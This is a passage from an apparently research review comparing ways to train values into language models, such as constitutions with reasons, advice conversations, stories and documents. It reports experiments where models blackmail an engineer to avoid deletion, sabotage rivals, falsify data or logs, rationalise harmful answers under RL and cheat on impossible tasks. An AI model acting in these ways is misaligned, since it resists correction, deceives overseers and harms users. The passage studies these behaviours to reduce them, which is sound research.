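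Reasons had a clear advantage in the first model, but the gap between 0% and 2% in the second is too small to mean much. Subrules helped in both models, so a developer can also improve a rule by covering more cases. General advice isn't a good substitute for reasons or subrules, since concrete guidance worked better than principles like behaving as an ethical human would.

Other research supports the use of detailed rules. The method in *SpecAlign* (2026) annotates the rules in a company's own specification and generates pairs of better and worse answers near the boundary of what each rule allows. Training on these pairs made several models follow the specifications more closely without making them overcautious. This is good evidence that models can learn to follow rules by training on them, but weaker evidence about situations that no rule covers, where reasons should matter most. *AI Value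 Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues on similar grounds that a constitution favouring judgment should, in principle, work better when social norms change.

Google DeepMind's team found another weakness in short lists of instructions. When every training example gives the model a chance to show a trait, the model may learn to show it everywhere. An early version trained on examples of asking for clarification of vague requests also asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?" The team got its best results from a document that also explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to show them. It didn't test this explanation separately, so other improvements to the data may have contributed to the results.

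### Reasons that made little difference

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger found little benefit from giving reasons for rules. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules, which covered harm, honesty, cheating on evaluations, cheese and loyalty to America. The first constitution gave no reasons. The second stated that the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them. The third derived the other four rules from loyalty to America. Under it, for example, the model should avoid serious harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust.

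The models learned these reasons. When the researchers asked two of them to explain a choice, the one with assigned rules cited its constitution and the one with the American rationale cited benefits to America. But the reasons hardly affected their behavior. In the agentic misalignment test, the models with bare or assigned rules took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original gpt-oss-20b, and the model with the American rationale did so about as often.

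The researchers then used RL to reward harmful answers to requests disguised as mathematics problems. All three models became about equally harmful and explained away their harm rule about equally often. When asked how to shop with stolen card details, the model with assigned rules reasoned that the crime was not lethal, while the model with the American rationale reasoned that the user only wanted an analysis.

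This conflicts with Li and colleagues, who found that reasons made such excuses rarer. One difference is that Li and colleagues did not reward the models for breaking the rules. A reason may keep a model from drifting into a bad interpretation but fail when training rewards that interpretation. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model on each constitution, so chance could have hidden a moderate effect.

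The quality of the reason may matter too. A model can accept that America's reputation is important and still conclude that one answer to one user won't damage it. By contrast, Li and colleagues explained at length why an AI facing replacement should distrust its own reasoning, and that explanation applies directly to the temptation in their test. Claude also wrote the training documents for all three constitutions in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, and it may have added its own reasons when discussing the bare rules. That would have made the three sets of documents more alike than the constitutions were.

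### Refusals with and without reasons

Demonstrations can also include reasons. To reduce blackmail, Kutasov and colleagues first trained on scenarios that closely resembled the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant could pursue a strong goal by unethical means, such as sabotaging a rival AI. The researchers discarded every response in which the assistant acted unethically and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the others.

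Each training example showed the right behaviour in a situation much like the tests, but the training reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The three tests involved blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

The researchers then gave the model extra hidden instructions, collected new responses, and removed the instructions before training. The best version of the instructions told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty and oppose deception. It also told the model to object openly to unjust rules but leave the final decision to people. Training on the resulting responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

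Two sample responses show the difference. In the one written without the extra instructions, an assistant that assesses damaged ship propellers refuses to sabotage its competitor. It spends most of the answer on its goals and the competitor's faults, and only a sentence on why sabotage would be wrong. In the one written with the instructions, an assistant could save itself by falsifying performance data. It sets out its obligations, objects that the comparison with the other system is unfair, and decides to raise the objection through proper channels. The reasoning appears in the visible answers because the researchers had switched off the model's private reasoning.

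Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Differences in dataset size don't explain the result, since they found much the same when they cut some of the datasets to 8,000 conversations each. But the extra instructions probably improved the assistant's actions as well as its explanations. For example, an assistant that reports an unfair comparison has done more than decline to cheat. To isolate the effect of the reasons, the researchers would have to delete them from the better responses and keep the actions.

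### Advice on other people's dilemmas

The most efficient training data put the user, rather than the AI, in the dilemma. In these "difficult advice" conversations, a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight asks Claude what to do.

In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act more freely. Staff must currently approve any measure that could affect more than 10% of the network, and attackers are exploiting the delay. Claude declines to pick a new threshold, because it doesn't know the grid and the decision should involve the people who run it. It asks why an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. It suggests automating only the measures that are easy to reverse and speeding up human approval for the rest.

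Claude produced the conversations from principles in the constitution. For each principle, it invented situations and wrote the user's message, then revised the message to sound more like a real person. It answered with the relevant part of the constitution in view, and a new copy of Claude rewrote the answer to fit the constitution more closely.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
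|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Near copies of the tests, ordinary refusals | 30 million | 15% |
| Near copies, responses with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Near copies, responses with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, without the revised user messages | – | 2% |
| Difficult advice, without the rewritten answers | – | 19% |

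Training on three million tokens of advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of near copies. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a broader automated assessment.

The model's reasoning in the blackmail test changed too. Models that blackmailed the engineer often argued that they could no longer serve their assigned goal if he deleted them. After the advice training taught it to weigh other people's dilemmas, the model applied this to its own. One response considered five options, including gossiping to the engineer's superiors, and noted that the company had properly approved the deletion. It added that people should shut down any AI that would use blackmail to survive.

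Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on similar conversations and found mild to significant improvements in all four of its safety tests. In one test, the model plays a therapist whose client tries to draw it into delusions. Two companies have therefore found that training on chats that contain advice can improve a model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

The 19% in the last row makes it less clear that including reasons is what helps. Claude wrote the unrevised answers under instructions to follow the constitution, so they presumably contained reasons too, yet training on them was hardly better than no training. The final rewriting may have supplied better reasons, better advice or just more consistent answers. The experiment shows that the quality of the answers matters a great deal, but it doesn't show which of these improvements made the difference.

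### The purpose of a rule

A directive specifies what to do in the cases it names. An explanation adds the purpose, which can guide a model when the rule's wording is misleading or doesn't cover a case. For example, a model can use a bare rule against irreversible actions to justify resisting its own deletion, since deletion is irreversible. If the spec explains that the rule protects people's ability to correct mistakes, this justification fails, because resisting deletion would weaken that ability. A subrule that excludes the model's own deletion would also block this justification, but it would not block other excuses.

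A sentence with "because" in it isn't always an explanation in this sense. "Follow this rule because your constitution assigns it" doesn't give the rule's purpose, so it doesn't help with a case the rule doesn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues had better results with documents that discuss the constitution than with ones that treat it as a set of prescriptions. They suspect that discussion lets the model explore the details.

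Stories can also give purposes. Marrow hands over its pumps because it might be wrong without knowing it, and Anthropic's later stories narrate the AI's reasons for its decisions. The advice conversations show that a model can improve greatly without such a character. They have invented users and pose dilemmas, but the replies explain and recommend rather than complete a plot. Blackmail remained at 19% after training on the collection of constitution documents that emphasised stories, and misbehaviour averaged about 1% after the advice training. The tests and training differed, so these figures can't rank the two approaches.

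If stories help only because they give reasons, a story that shows an AI behaving well without explaining why should have little effect. Anthropic's first stories do not clearly contradict this. Although the prompt for them asked only for an AI that embodies the spec, it also contained the spec's full text, so the base model may well have written the spec's reasons into the stories.

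## What a story adds when the content is held equal

To find out whether the story form has its own effect, researchers have to compare a story with another kind of text that carries the same message. Communication researchers have done this with people, often using health messages. The experiments on language models made similar comparisons, but each also changed something besides the form.

### Stories against no message

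*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) pooled 77 comparisons from randomised experiments with films, television series, radio dramas and podcasts. In 63 of them, the control group received no message or an unrelated one. On average, watching or hearing the story moved people towards its message by 0.28 standard deviations in attitudes, 0.32 in beliefs, 0.30 in intentions and 0.21 in behaviour. All four averages are reliably above zero.

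These results have two limits for someone who wants to teach values. Rahmani and colleagues note that the stories mostly changed attitudes to the specific issues they covered, and that few experiments found a broad change in what people value. The effects were also larger in laboratory experiments (0.32) than in field experiments (0.11), where people encountered the stories in more natural settings.

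A comparison with no message also can't show what the story form contributes. Let C be the effect the content would have in any form, and G the extra effect of telling it as a story. Then

story against nothing = C + G

story against the same content in another form = G

A drama that tells viewers about a vaccine they had never heard of will probably have more effect than no message, even if G is zero. The same applies to Anthropic's first experiment with stories, because the comparison model had no document training.

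### Stories against the same message

Only 14 of the comparisons that Rahmani and colleagues found set a story against a non-narrative message with equivalent information.

| Outcome | Story against nothing | Story against an equivalent message | 95% interval for the equivalent message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 0.28 | 0.44 | −0.54 to 1.43 |
| Beliefs | 0.32 | 0.01 | −0.32 to 0.34 |
| Intentions | 0.30 | 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.47 |
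| Behaviour | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.16 to 0.44 |
| All outcomes | 0.24 | 0.23 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

Every interval in the last column includes zero. The best guess is still that stories have some advantage, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to a large benefit. The bottom row also shows how uncertain the estimate is. Stories beat no message by 0.24 and plain messages by 0.23, which would mean that plain messages have almost no effect. That is hard to believe, and subtracting the averages isn't really valid because they come from different sets of studies.

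Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that they attract an audience. In one of the experiments, participants found a film drama about detecting cervical cancer more interesting and enjoyable than an instructional film on the subject. None of the 14 comparisons let people choose whether to watch, so they couldn't measure how many more people a story would reach. This advantage would help a health campaign a lot, but it wouldn't help an AI developer, who decides what the model is trained on.

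### Earlier estimates

*Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) combined 25 studies with 9,330 participants. The correlation between the story form and persuasion was 0.063, or a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations. Stories had a significant effect in audio and video but not in print.

By contrast, *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) found correlations of 0.17 to 0.23, or about 0.35 to 0.47 standard deviations. According to Rahmani and colleagues, that analysis compared stories with control conditions, so its figures include the effect of the content. The gap between the two estimates is what one would expect if most of the effect came from the content, though the studies also covered different subjects.

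Braddock and Dillard found that the medium made no difference, so the weak result for print may not be especially relevant to language models, even though they learn from text.

*The persuasive effects of narratives* (Ma and Nan, 2025) examined 30 earlier reviews and found an overall advantage for stories. The evidence was mixed for comparisons with statistics and clearer for other comparisons. One meta-analysis, *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. That could matter to a developer who cares more about conduct than stated opinions. But in the direct comparisons in Rahmani and colleagues' analysis, the advantage for intentions was only 0.11, with an interval that includes zero.

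### Forty thousand stories about a benevolent being

One of the two fiction collections that Geodesic Research tried came from a project called Hyperstition and is about a virtuous being with a symbol for a name. *Silicon Morality Plays*, the project's progress report, describes a plan for the being to love humanity and keep to Anthropic's constitution even when others press it not to. The stories don't call the being an AI, so they could avoid what a model has already learned from fiction about treacherous machines.

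The collection contained about 40,000 stories of roughly 10,000 words each, or half a billion tokens in total. Settings include ancient Egypt, Song Dynasty China and the Great Depression, and some stories take the form of folk tales or journal entries. The being may be the protagonist, an adviser or a member of the household. Each story illustrates three principles from the constitution. After training, the researchers told the model in its hidden instructions that it was one of these beings.

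This had a mildly positive effect, but the stories' creators tentatively concluded that fiction worked less well than dense, repetitive text stating that the beings are always good and that the model is one of them. They found that the stories needed far more repetition to train a model, even though they were already too repetitive for people to enjoy.

In an online discussion, Tice and colleagues suggested that these stories did worse than their main documents about AIs facing dilemmas because the stories were closer to novels, with perhaps only a twentieth as many direct descriptions per token of how the beings should behave. If that rough guess is right, half a billion tokens of stories contain as much direct description as 25 million tokens of the main documents.

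The denser documents were also closer to the test questions, and a reader in the same discussion suspected that this was largely why they worked. The stories required an extra step, since the model had to apply what it had learned about an angelic being in ancient Egypt to an AI choosing how to design its successor.

Another difficulty with stories is that a plot usually needs opposition, so a story about a value often describes the opposite of that value, which an essay can leave out. For principles such as avoiding racism or preventing human extinction, the obvious antagonists were a very racist man and a "Doctor Apocalypse", and the makers of the stories had to work around them.

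*Alignment midtraining for animals* deliberately repeated phrases such as "welfare considerations" and "sentient beings" across its documents while varying the setting, drawing on 50 institutions and 40 subject areas. The researchers reasoned that repetition would strengthen the association between compassion and good results, and that varied settings would help it generalise. They didn't compare these documents with less repetitive ones.

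### Two memos about one rule

Baines and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison with their invented shipping office, because they vary whether a text shows a rule being applied but keep the type of text much the same.

The office assigns each trading run to a crew by the rules in its charter. To qualify, a crew must be skilled enough, must have done fewer than three runs that week, and must have any specialty the run requires. Among the crews that qualify, the run goes to the one with the fewest runs that year. Ties go to the crew that has waited longest since its last run, then to the one with the most deferrals that quarter, and finally to the one with the lowest registry rank. The price a crew charges does not affect the choice.

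The training documents covered all seven rules. Baines and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 dispatch decisions in which only five of the rules determined the answer. The other two, the weekly limit and the deferral rule, appeared only in the documents. The researchers tested whether a model would apply these two rules when the choice of crew depended on them.

After training on 190 million tokens of charter documents, GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, chose the right crew in 53% of such cases, compared with 19% for a copy trained on unrelated documents. For the smaller Gemma 3 27B, the charter documents raised the rate from 26% to 37%.

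About half of the documents worked through a case, and the others described the rules in general terms. The paper includes a matched pair of company memos about the deferral rule. In the first, four crews are tied at 14 runs that year and 18 days of waiting. An operator wrongly picks Foxstar because of its registry rank, and the memo explains that the run belongs to Pearltide, which has four deferrals to Foxstar's two. The second memo explains why deferrals come third in the order and how to correct a faulty record.

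The researchers replaced the worked cases for the two rules missing from the fine-tuning with an equal amount of general description. They report that this reduced the uplift "by a factor of 0.73" for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma. The wording could mean that the models lost those shares of the uplift or kept them.

| Model | Unrelated documents | Charter documents with worked cases | Worked cases removed, if the factor is the share lost | Worked cases removed, if the factor is the share kept |
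|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19% | 53% | about 28% | about 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 37% | about 33% | about 30% |

On both readings, general description taught the rules less well than documents that also showed them at work.

Another of their experiments, on Gemma 3 12B, avoids this ambiguity by removing the worked cases for all seven rules. This time the fine-tuning examples fitted both the charter and a policy of choosing the cheapest crew, and the test measured which the model followed when the two conflicted. It followed the charter 22% of the time after training on unrelated documents, 65% after the usual charter documents and 37% after charter documents without worked cases. Removing the worked cases therefore eliminated about two thirds of the uplift. However, for the two rules absent from fine-tuning, neither set of charter documents helped this smaller model much.

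Adding worked cases to documents that taught dispatchers to maximise profit made little difference. The model chose the cheapest crew 81% of the time with the cases and 79% without them, compared with 69% after unrelated documents. One possible reason is that "choose the cheapest" is easy to describe, while the charter is a procedure with several steps and tie-breaks. If so, demonstrations would matter most for values that are hard to apply, such as knowing when to object to an order and when to drop the objection. The profit documents also had less room to change the model's choices, because it already favoured the cheapest crew.

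The split between showing and describing wasn't complete. The descriptive memo also gives the example of two tied crews, one with three deferrals and the other with one, and explains which should go first. Removing every such example might have lowered the scores further.

Chance is a bigger concern, since most of the figures come from a single training run. When the worked cases for the two rules were removed, Gemma 3 27B also did worse on the other five rules, falling from 75% to 64%, even though their worked cases were still in the collection. That drop is as large as the entire benefit the documents had given it on the two rules. GLM barely changed on the other five, going from 90% to 89%, so its results are more trustworthy.

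These memos are hardly stories. The first recounts a small incident, but it has no scene and doesn't describe anyone's thoughts or feelings. If training on memos like this can teach a model to apply a rule, some of the benefit of training on stories may come simply from showing the behaviour.

### Villains from the web

If models learn their character from training text, text about villains might make an assistant villainous. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues tested this with human-written text in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They first fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful advice and looked for internal features that became more active, much as Wang and colleagues had done with GPT-4o. Then they searched a million web pages for those that activated the harmful features most strongly.

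The search found descriptions of dark fictional characters, accounts of domination and manipulation, and a lot of sarcasm. Many of the pages were blog posts, opinion pieces or fan pages about fictional characters, so only some were narratives in the strict sense.

For each of three features, Vetter and colleagues selected 1,000 of these pages and made two sets of training conversations. In the first, a model wrote a question to suit each page, and the answer was the page, tidied up but with its content and tone preserved. In the second, GPT-4o-mini used the page only as a source of ideas and wrote a new question and answer. The researchers then asked each fine-tuned model eight open questions and counted the answers that were both coherent and clearly misaligned.

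Models trained on the tidied human text gave at most 4.6% misaligned answers. Gemma 3 27B gave that many, but 32% of its answers were incoherent. When trained on the newly written conversations, the same model gave 10.4% misaligned answers and 9.6% incoherent ones. Gemma 2 9B also gave 10.8% misaligned answers after training on conversations based on pages that Vetter and colleagues had found with a different model, Gemma 3.

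The difference between the human text and the new conversations is smaller than it looks, because an incoherent answer can't count as misaligned. Excluding incoherent answers, the misaligned share for Gemma 3 is about 6.7% after training on the human text and 11.5% after training on the new conversations. The human text seems to have failed partly because it damaged the model's ability to answer at all. The researchers also trained models on the untidied pages, and those models often produced something resembling a web page instead of a reply.

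The content of the pages still mattered. When Vetter and colleagues wrote conversations in the same way from randomly chosen pages, Gemma 3 gave only 4.0% misaligned answers. In 21 of 23 cases, fine-tuning on the raw pages increased the activity of the feature the pages were chosen for. The raw pages therefore changed the models' internal activity without reliably changing how the assistant behaved. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the conversations may work by linking the assistant's role to a character the model already knows from pretraining.

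The new conversations had both the form of a direct reply and the style of machine-written text, so the experiment can't show which made the difference. It also doesn't rule out that fiction can change an assistant. The short stories in *Story Imprinting* passed on a harmful habit, but they contained dialogues between someone asking for help and someone responding, which are much closer to an assistant's work than a fan page about a villain is.

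### Kinds of document about a constitution

Anthropic's comparison of document types held the subject constant. Kutasov and colleagues wrote several kinds of document to teach Claude's constitution:

- descriptions of Claude as an AI that follows the constitution
- descriptions of AIs in general as following it
- claims that an AI which follows one part of the constitution also follows the others, meant to link the traits together
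- imitations of ordinary pretraining text, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts
- open-ended discussions, like a student's report on their country's constitution

The imitations and the discussions taught the constitution best, and the imitations also did the most to reduce agentic misalignment. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this partly to the variety of formats. Documents that only asserted that Claude has certain traits were less effective, even though they could state the intended behaviour very directly, so the density of direct statements can't be all that matters.

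This comparison didn't treat fiction as a separate category. The instructions for the imitations recommend stories about well-behaved AIs, among other kinds of documents, so the category that performed best could include fiction alongside essays and interviews. Stories may be useful as one format among many.

### What else changed with the form

| Comparison | Worked better | Worked less well | What differed |
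|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Documents about AIs facing dilemmas | Long stories about benevolent beings | Genre, density, closeness to the test |
| Baines and colleagues | Memos and articles, half with worked cases | Similar texts without worked cases | Whether the text shows the behaviour |
| Vetter and colleagues | Machine-written questions and answers | Human-written web pages used as answers | Author, format, exact content |
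| Kutasov and colleagues | Varied imitations of pretraining text, open discussion | Assertions about Claude or other AIs | Variety, style of discussion |

None of these experiments changed genre alone. Their results make sense together if a model learns a value mainly from passages in which the value determines what someone does. A model would then learn more from a text with many such passages, and what it learned would carry over more easily to the assistant's behavior if the text resembled situations the assistant meets.

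Geodesic's finding that dense documents seemed to beat stories is probably consistent with the shipping office result, where worked cases did better than general description. The dense documents, by Tice and colleagues, each followed an AI through a choice, so they weren't bare statements. They probably showed the desired behaviour far more often per token than the long stories did, so we would also expect them to do better based on the shipping office result.

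The same idea fits the success of Anthropic's shorter stories, which centred on the AI's decisions. It also fits the toy calculation about personas, where choices that required a sacrifice made up for much of a story's extra length.

The effect of format seems to depend on what is measured. In Vetter and colleagues' experiment, conversations changed behaviour more than web pages did. Anthropic's documents taught the constitution better than chats did, but the advantage was mainly in recall. A developer may therefore need documents to teach a model what a principle says and conversations to make the assistant act on it.

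A rival explanation gives genre a larger role. If only a capable model can draw a general lesson from a character's conduct, stories might have an advantage that couldn't appear in Geodesic's small models and that could grow as models improve. The existing experiments can't rule this out, because the models trained on denser stories were also more capable.

### An experiment that would isolate the story

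A direct test would cross genre with reasons. The researchers would write every scenario in four versions, all showing the same behaviour. Here is the shutdown of Marrow, the pump program, in each version:

| | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Story | Ilse ordered Marrow to shut down with four hours of rain still to come. Her coat, it noted, had dripped all over the control room floor. It told her it would rather keep running, then handed over the pumps and shut down. | Ilse ordered Marrow to shut down with four hours of rain still to come. It might have a fault, it thought, that only she could see. It told her it would rather keep running, then handed over the pumps and shut down. |
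| Exposition | Duty engineers sometimes order pump programs to shut down while heavy rain is falling. Their wet coats tend to drip all over the control room floor. A typical log reads: "I would rather keep running. All pumps handed over. Shutting down now." | Duty engineers sometimes order pump programs to shut down while heavy rain is falling. A program might have a fault that only the engineer could see. A typical log reads: "I would rather keep running. All pumps handed over. Shutting down now." |

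Each version has 42 words and shows one program objecting openly and then complying. The versions on the right also give one reason, while those on the left fill the space with a remark about wet coats. The expository versions quote a typical log instead of following a particular program through an event. In the story, the reason belongs to a character who acts on it, while in the exposition it comes from the writer. No rewriting can remove this difference, and the experiment should leave it in because it is part of what defines a story.

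One model should write all four versions from a shared outline, to keep authorship the same. A second model could count the passages that show or explain the value, and the researchers would discard any scenario where the counts differed between versions. They would then train copies of one base model on equal numbers of tokens and give every copy the same chat training. The test should include ordinary tasks as well as honeypots, because honeypots themselves read like stories.

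Suppose that, compared with a copy trained on unrelated text, the share of good choices rises by these invented amounts:

| | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 14 points | 24 points |
| Exposition | 6 points | 22 points |

Stories raise the share by 19 points on average and exposition by 14, so the effect of genre is 5 points. Texts with reasons raise it by 23 points on average and texts without them by 10, so the effect of reasons is 13 points. Reasons add less to a story (10 points) than to exposition (16). This would suggest that a model can infer part of the purpose from a character's conduct, and that a story is most useful when the text gives no reasons.

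A single copy per version wouldn't be enough to detect a difference of 5 points. If repeated training runs on the same text vary with a standard deviation of s points, and there are n runs for each of the four versions, the standard error of the genre effect is

s / √n

With s = 5 and four runs per version, or 16 trained copies in total, the standard error is 2.5 points, so a genre effect of 5 points would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. Repeating the experiment with a small and a large base model would test whether stories work only on more capable models, but it would take at least twice as many runs.

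Matching the number of relevant passages makes these stories far denser than ordinary fiction. A developer with a fixed number of training tokens would also want to know how well stories of natural length work, with their weather, minor characters and conversations about other things. A fifth version could test this by using longer stories about fewer scenarios, with the same total number of tokens. If the dense stories beat exposition and the longer ones lost to it, the story form would be helping, but by less than the extra length hurt. The developer should then write stories not much longer than the ones about Marrow above.

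## How long the effect lasts

A lesson lasts in a person if it survives weeks of forgetting and other influences, and in a model if it survives further training. Researchers have compared how long the effects of stories and plain messages last in people. In models, they have so far studied only whether the effects of document training last at all, and their findings conflict.

### Two weeks after reading

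Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested whether false claims in a story lose their influence after the reader finishes it. At the University of Cologne, 58 people read a 19-page story about a student whose parents and friends stage his kidnapping. Its characters mention 16 claims about the real world, eight of them false, such as that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. A control group of 23 people read an unrelated story. Half of the participants rated the claims right after reading, and the other half two weeks later. The table shows how far the kidnapping story's readers differed from the control group on nine-point scales.

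| | Right after reading | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the truth after reading a false claim | −0.34 | −0.61 |
| Agreement with the truth after reading a true claim | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Certainty after reading a false claim | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Certainty after reading a true claim | 0.38 | 0.12 |

The false claims appeared to have more influence after two weeks than at first. Psychologists call this a sleeper effect, a term that goes back to work by Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield in 1949. The usual explanation involves a discounting cue, a reason to distrust the message. A reader who knows that a claim comes from a novel may give it little weight at first. If she then forgets the source faster than the claim, she comes to believe the claim more. Appel and Richter suggest that this happens with stories because absorbed readers form vivid memories of events and pay little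 attention to where each piece of information came from.

General theories of persuasion predict the opposite. According to them, a change of mind lasts when people have thought the arguments through, which readers of a story seldom do. In this experiment, the false claims affected people who enjoy effortful thinking as much as they affected others, which is also evidence against those theories.

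The false claims clearly still had an influence after two weeks, but the evidence that this influence grew is weaker than the averages suggest. Appel and Richter's significant result concerns the gap between true and false claims, which widened from 0.34 to 0.76 points. More than a third of the widening came from the true claims. The effect of the false claims alone grew by 0.27 points, with a standard error of about 0.18, so this growth could be due to chance.

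The discounting explanation also depends on readers distrusting fiction, but Green and Brock found that labeling a story as fiction made almost no difference to their readers. Appel and Richter did not measure absorption or memory for the source. They propose reminding people of a claim's source just before they rate it. If the explanation is right, the reminder should remove the growth in the effect.

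A developer can draw only limited conclusions from the experiment because it tested factual beliefs rather than values and compared the story with an unrelated story. An essay containing the same false claims might have had an equally lasting effect.

### Fourteen studies with a later test

Oschatz and Marker's meta-analysis compared stories with non-narrative messages across 14 studies. In each study, people read, watched or heard a single message, then answered questions right afterwards and again between 1 and 180 days later. The average delay was about two months. All but two of the studies dealt with health.

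The researchers considered three possibilities. The effect of a story might fade faster than that of an explicit message, because people absorbed in a plot think less about the arguments. It might fade more slowly, because people go on thinking about the characters. Or both effects might fade at the same rate as other media crowd them out.

| Outcome | Advantage of stories right afterwards (d) | Advantage later (d) | 95% interval for the later advantage |
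|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.36 |
| Intentions | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.23 |
| Beliefs | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.11 to 0.34 |
| Behaviour | – | 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.28 |
| All outcomes | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.06 to 0.26 |

The overall advantage of stories was almost the same at both times, with no statistically significant difference. Stories had a lasting advantage for attitudes and intentions, but no reliable lasting advantage for beliefs, where Appel and Richter had reported growth.

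A story's advantage over a brochure can stay the same while both effects fade. Suppose the story moves people by 0.40 standard deviations at first and the brochure moves them by 0.26. If both effects shrink by 0.20 over two months, the gap is still 0.14, although half of the story's effect is gone.

The advantage may also shrink over longer periods. Oschatz and Marker compared its size with the length of the delay and found a slope of −0.002, which they describe as close to zero. If this is the change in d per day, as their coding of the delays suggests, the advantage would fall by 0.12 over two months, which is most of it. The slope is weak evidence of decline because studies with long delays may also have differed in other ways, but it is a reason not to assume that the advantage is permanent.

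People were more absorbed in the stories than in the other messages, and this accounted for a small part of the stories' advantage right afterwards. The researchers found no reliable link between absorption and the advantage at the later test, but only seven studies had measured such reactions and the analysis had little statistical power.

Nearly all the stories that developers write for training are fiction. The later advantage was 0.08 in the seven studies that used fiction, with an interval that just includes zero, and 0.11 in the four that used true stories, with an interval that excludes zero. These estimates are too close to give much reason to prefer true stories, but they don't show that fiction has a lasting advantage.

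These findings don't carry over directly to models. A sleeper effect depends on people forgetting where a claim came from, but a model doesn't lose information just because time passes. The experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues also suggest that a model may not store the source as a separate memory that could fade.

### RL that rewards the same values

To find out whether the effect of constitution documents would survive RL, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four copies of a model from Claude's small Haiku class:

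1. The baseline copy trained on generic chats and agent tasks, mostly harmless work such as mathematics and coding.
2. Another copy trained on constitution documents and then on the same generic data.
3. Another trained on constitution documents and then on high-quality chats about avoiding harm.
4. The last trained on constitution documents and then on chats in which the assistant answers questions about its own values in line with the constitution.

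Kutasov and colleagues then ran RL that rewarded harmless conduct and tested the copies during training. The benefits of the documents and the high-quality chats lasted in the honeypots, on questions about the constitution and in an automated assessment of general conduct. The baseline also improved during RL, but the copies with the extra training ended up better. The researchers conclude that documents and RL reinforce each other.

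How to measure persistence is not obvious when every copy improves. Suppose that during RL the baseline's misconduct rate falls from 40% to 20%, while the rate for a copy trained on documents falls from 20% to 5%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 15, so the persistence ratio r is 0.75 and the documents' effect has weakened by that measure. But relative to the baseline's rate, the effect has strengthened, because the copy trained on documents went from misbehaving half as often as the baseline to a quarter as often.

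The RL made the test demanding because it gave the baseline ample opportunity to catch up. But it did not reward the model for abandoning the constitution, which made the test less demanding. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their documents would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

Tice and colleagues also found that much of their documents' effect survived further training. They trained their small models on about two million chats and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, some of which taught the models to refuse harmful requests. Afterwards, when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs chose the harmful action on 9% of the matching questions, compared with 34% for the baseline. The gap was 36 points before this training and 25 after it, so r, the fraction that remained, is about 0.7,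 although the earlier test did not include the instruction to be harmless.

Tice and colleagues' model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs also ended up choosing the harmful action less often than the baseline. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training. This is not a good reason to use such documents, because when the researchers added them late in training, the harm remained after the training on chats.

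### Reasoning training without safety data

OpenAI tested the documents by Tice and colleagues under different conditions. It took a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models, and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, a second on 230,000 about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. It then gave all three copies supervised training and RL on mathematics, coding and question answering. It left out safety training because that could have strengthened or hidden the effect of the documents.

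They used tests that resembled the documents less and less. On the two-option questions that Tice and colleagues had written, the copies ranked as expected, with the one trained on good documents doing best and the one trained on bad documents doing worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three copies also chose the good action far more often than the original models had, which left less room for the documents to help.

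This order did not hold in chats. The seven chat tests included compliance with OpenAI's model spec and real ChatGPT conversations that tended to draw out deception. On five of the tests, the copy trained on good documents and the copy trained on bad ones did about equally well. The copy trained on good documents did better on the blackmail test, and the one trained on bad documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being in difficult trade-offs. Both did at least as well as the copy trained without documents on all seven tests.

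When the three copies worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. In one set of programming tasks, the stated requirements were impossible to meet, so a model could pass only by cheating. The copy trained on good documents did best at avoiding colluding with other agents and falsifying logs, but worst at a task that involved verifying long documents.

Both kinds of document helped in chats, so their shared features may matter more than how the AIs in them behave. OpenAI's researchers suggest that any text about AI misconduct may make the subject more prominent in the model, which could then learn good conduct from RL more efficiently. They also raise the less welcome possibility that the documents make a model better at recognising tests.

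These results partly reflect how well the effect generalised, not only how long it lasted. If the documents never affected the agent tasks, later training had no effect to remove. The clearer evidence of fading comes from the bad documents, whose harmful effect on tests close to the documents tended to disappear during reasoning training. OpenAI also found that additional RL changed scores on the distant tests more than the choice of documents did, usually for the better.

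### When one example in fifty disagrees

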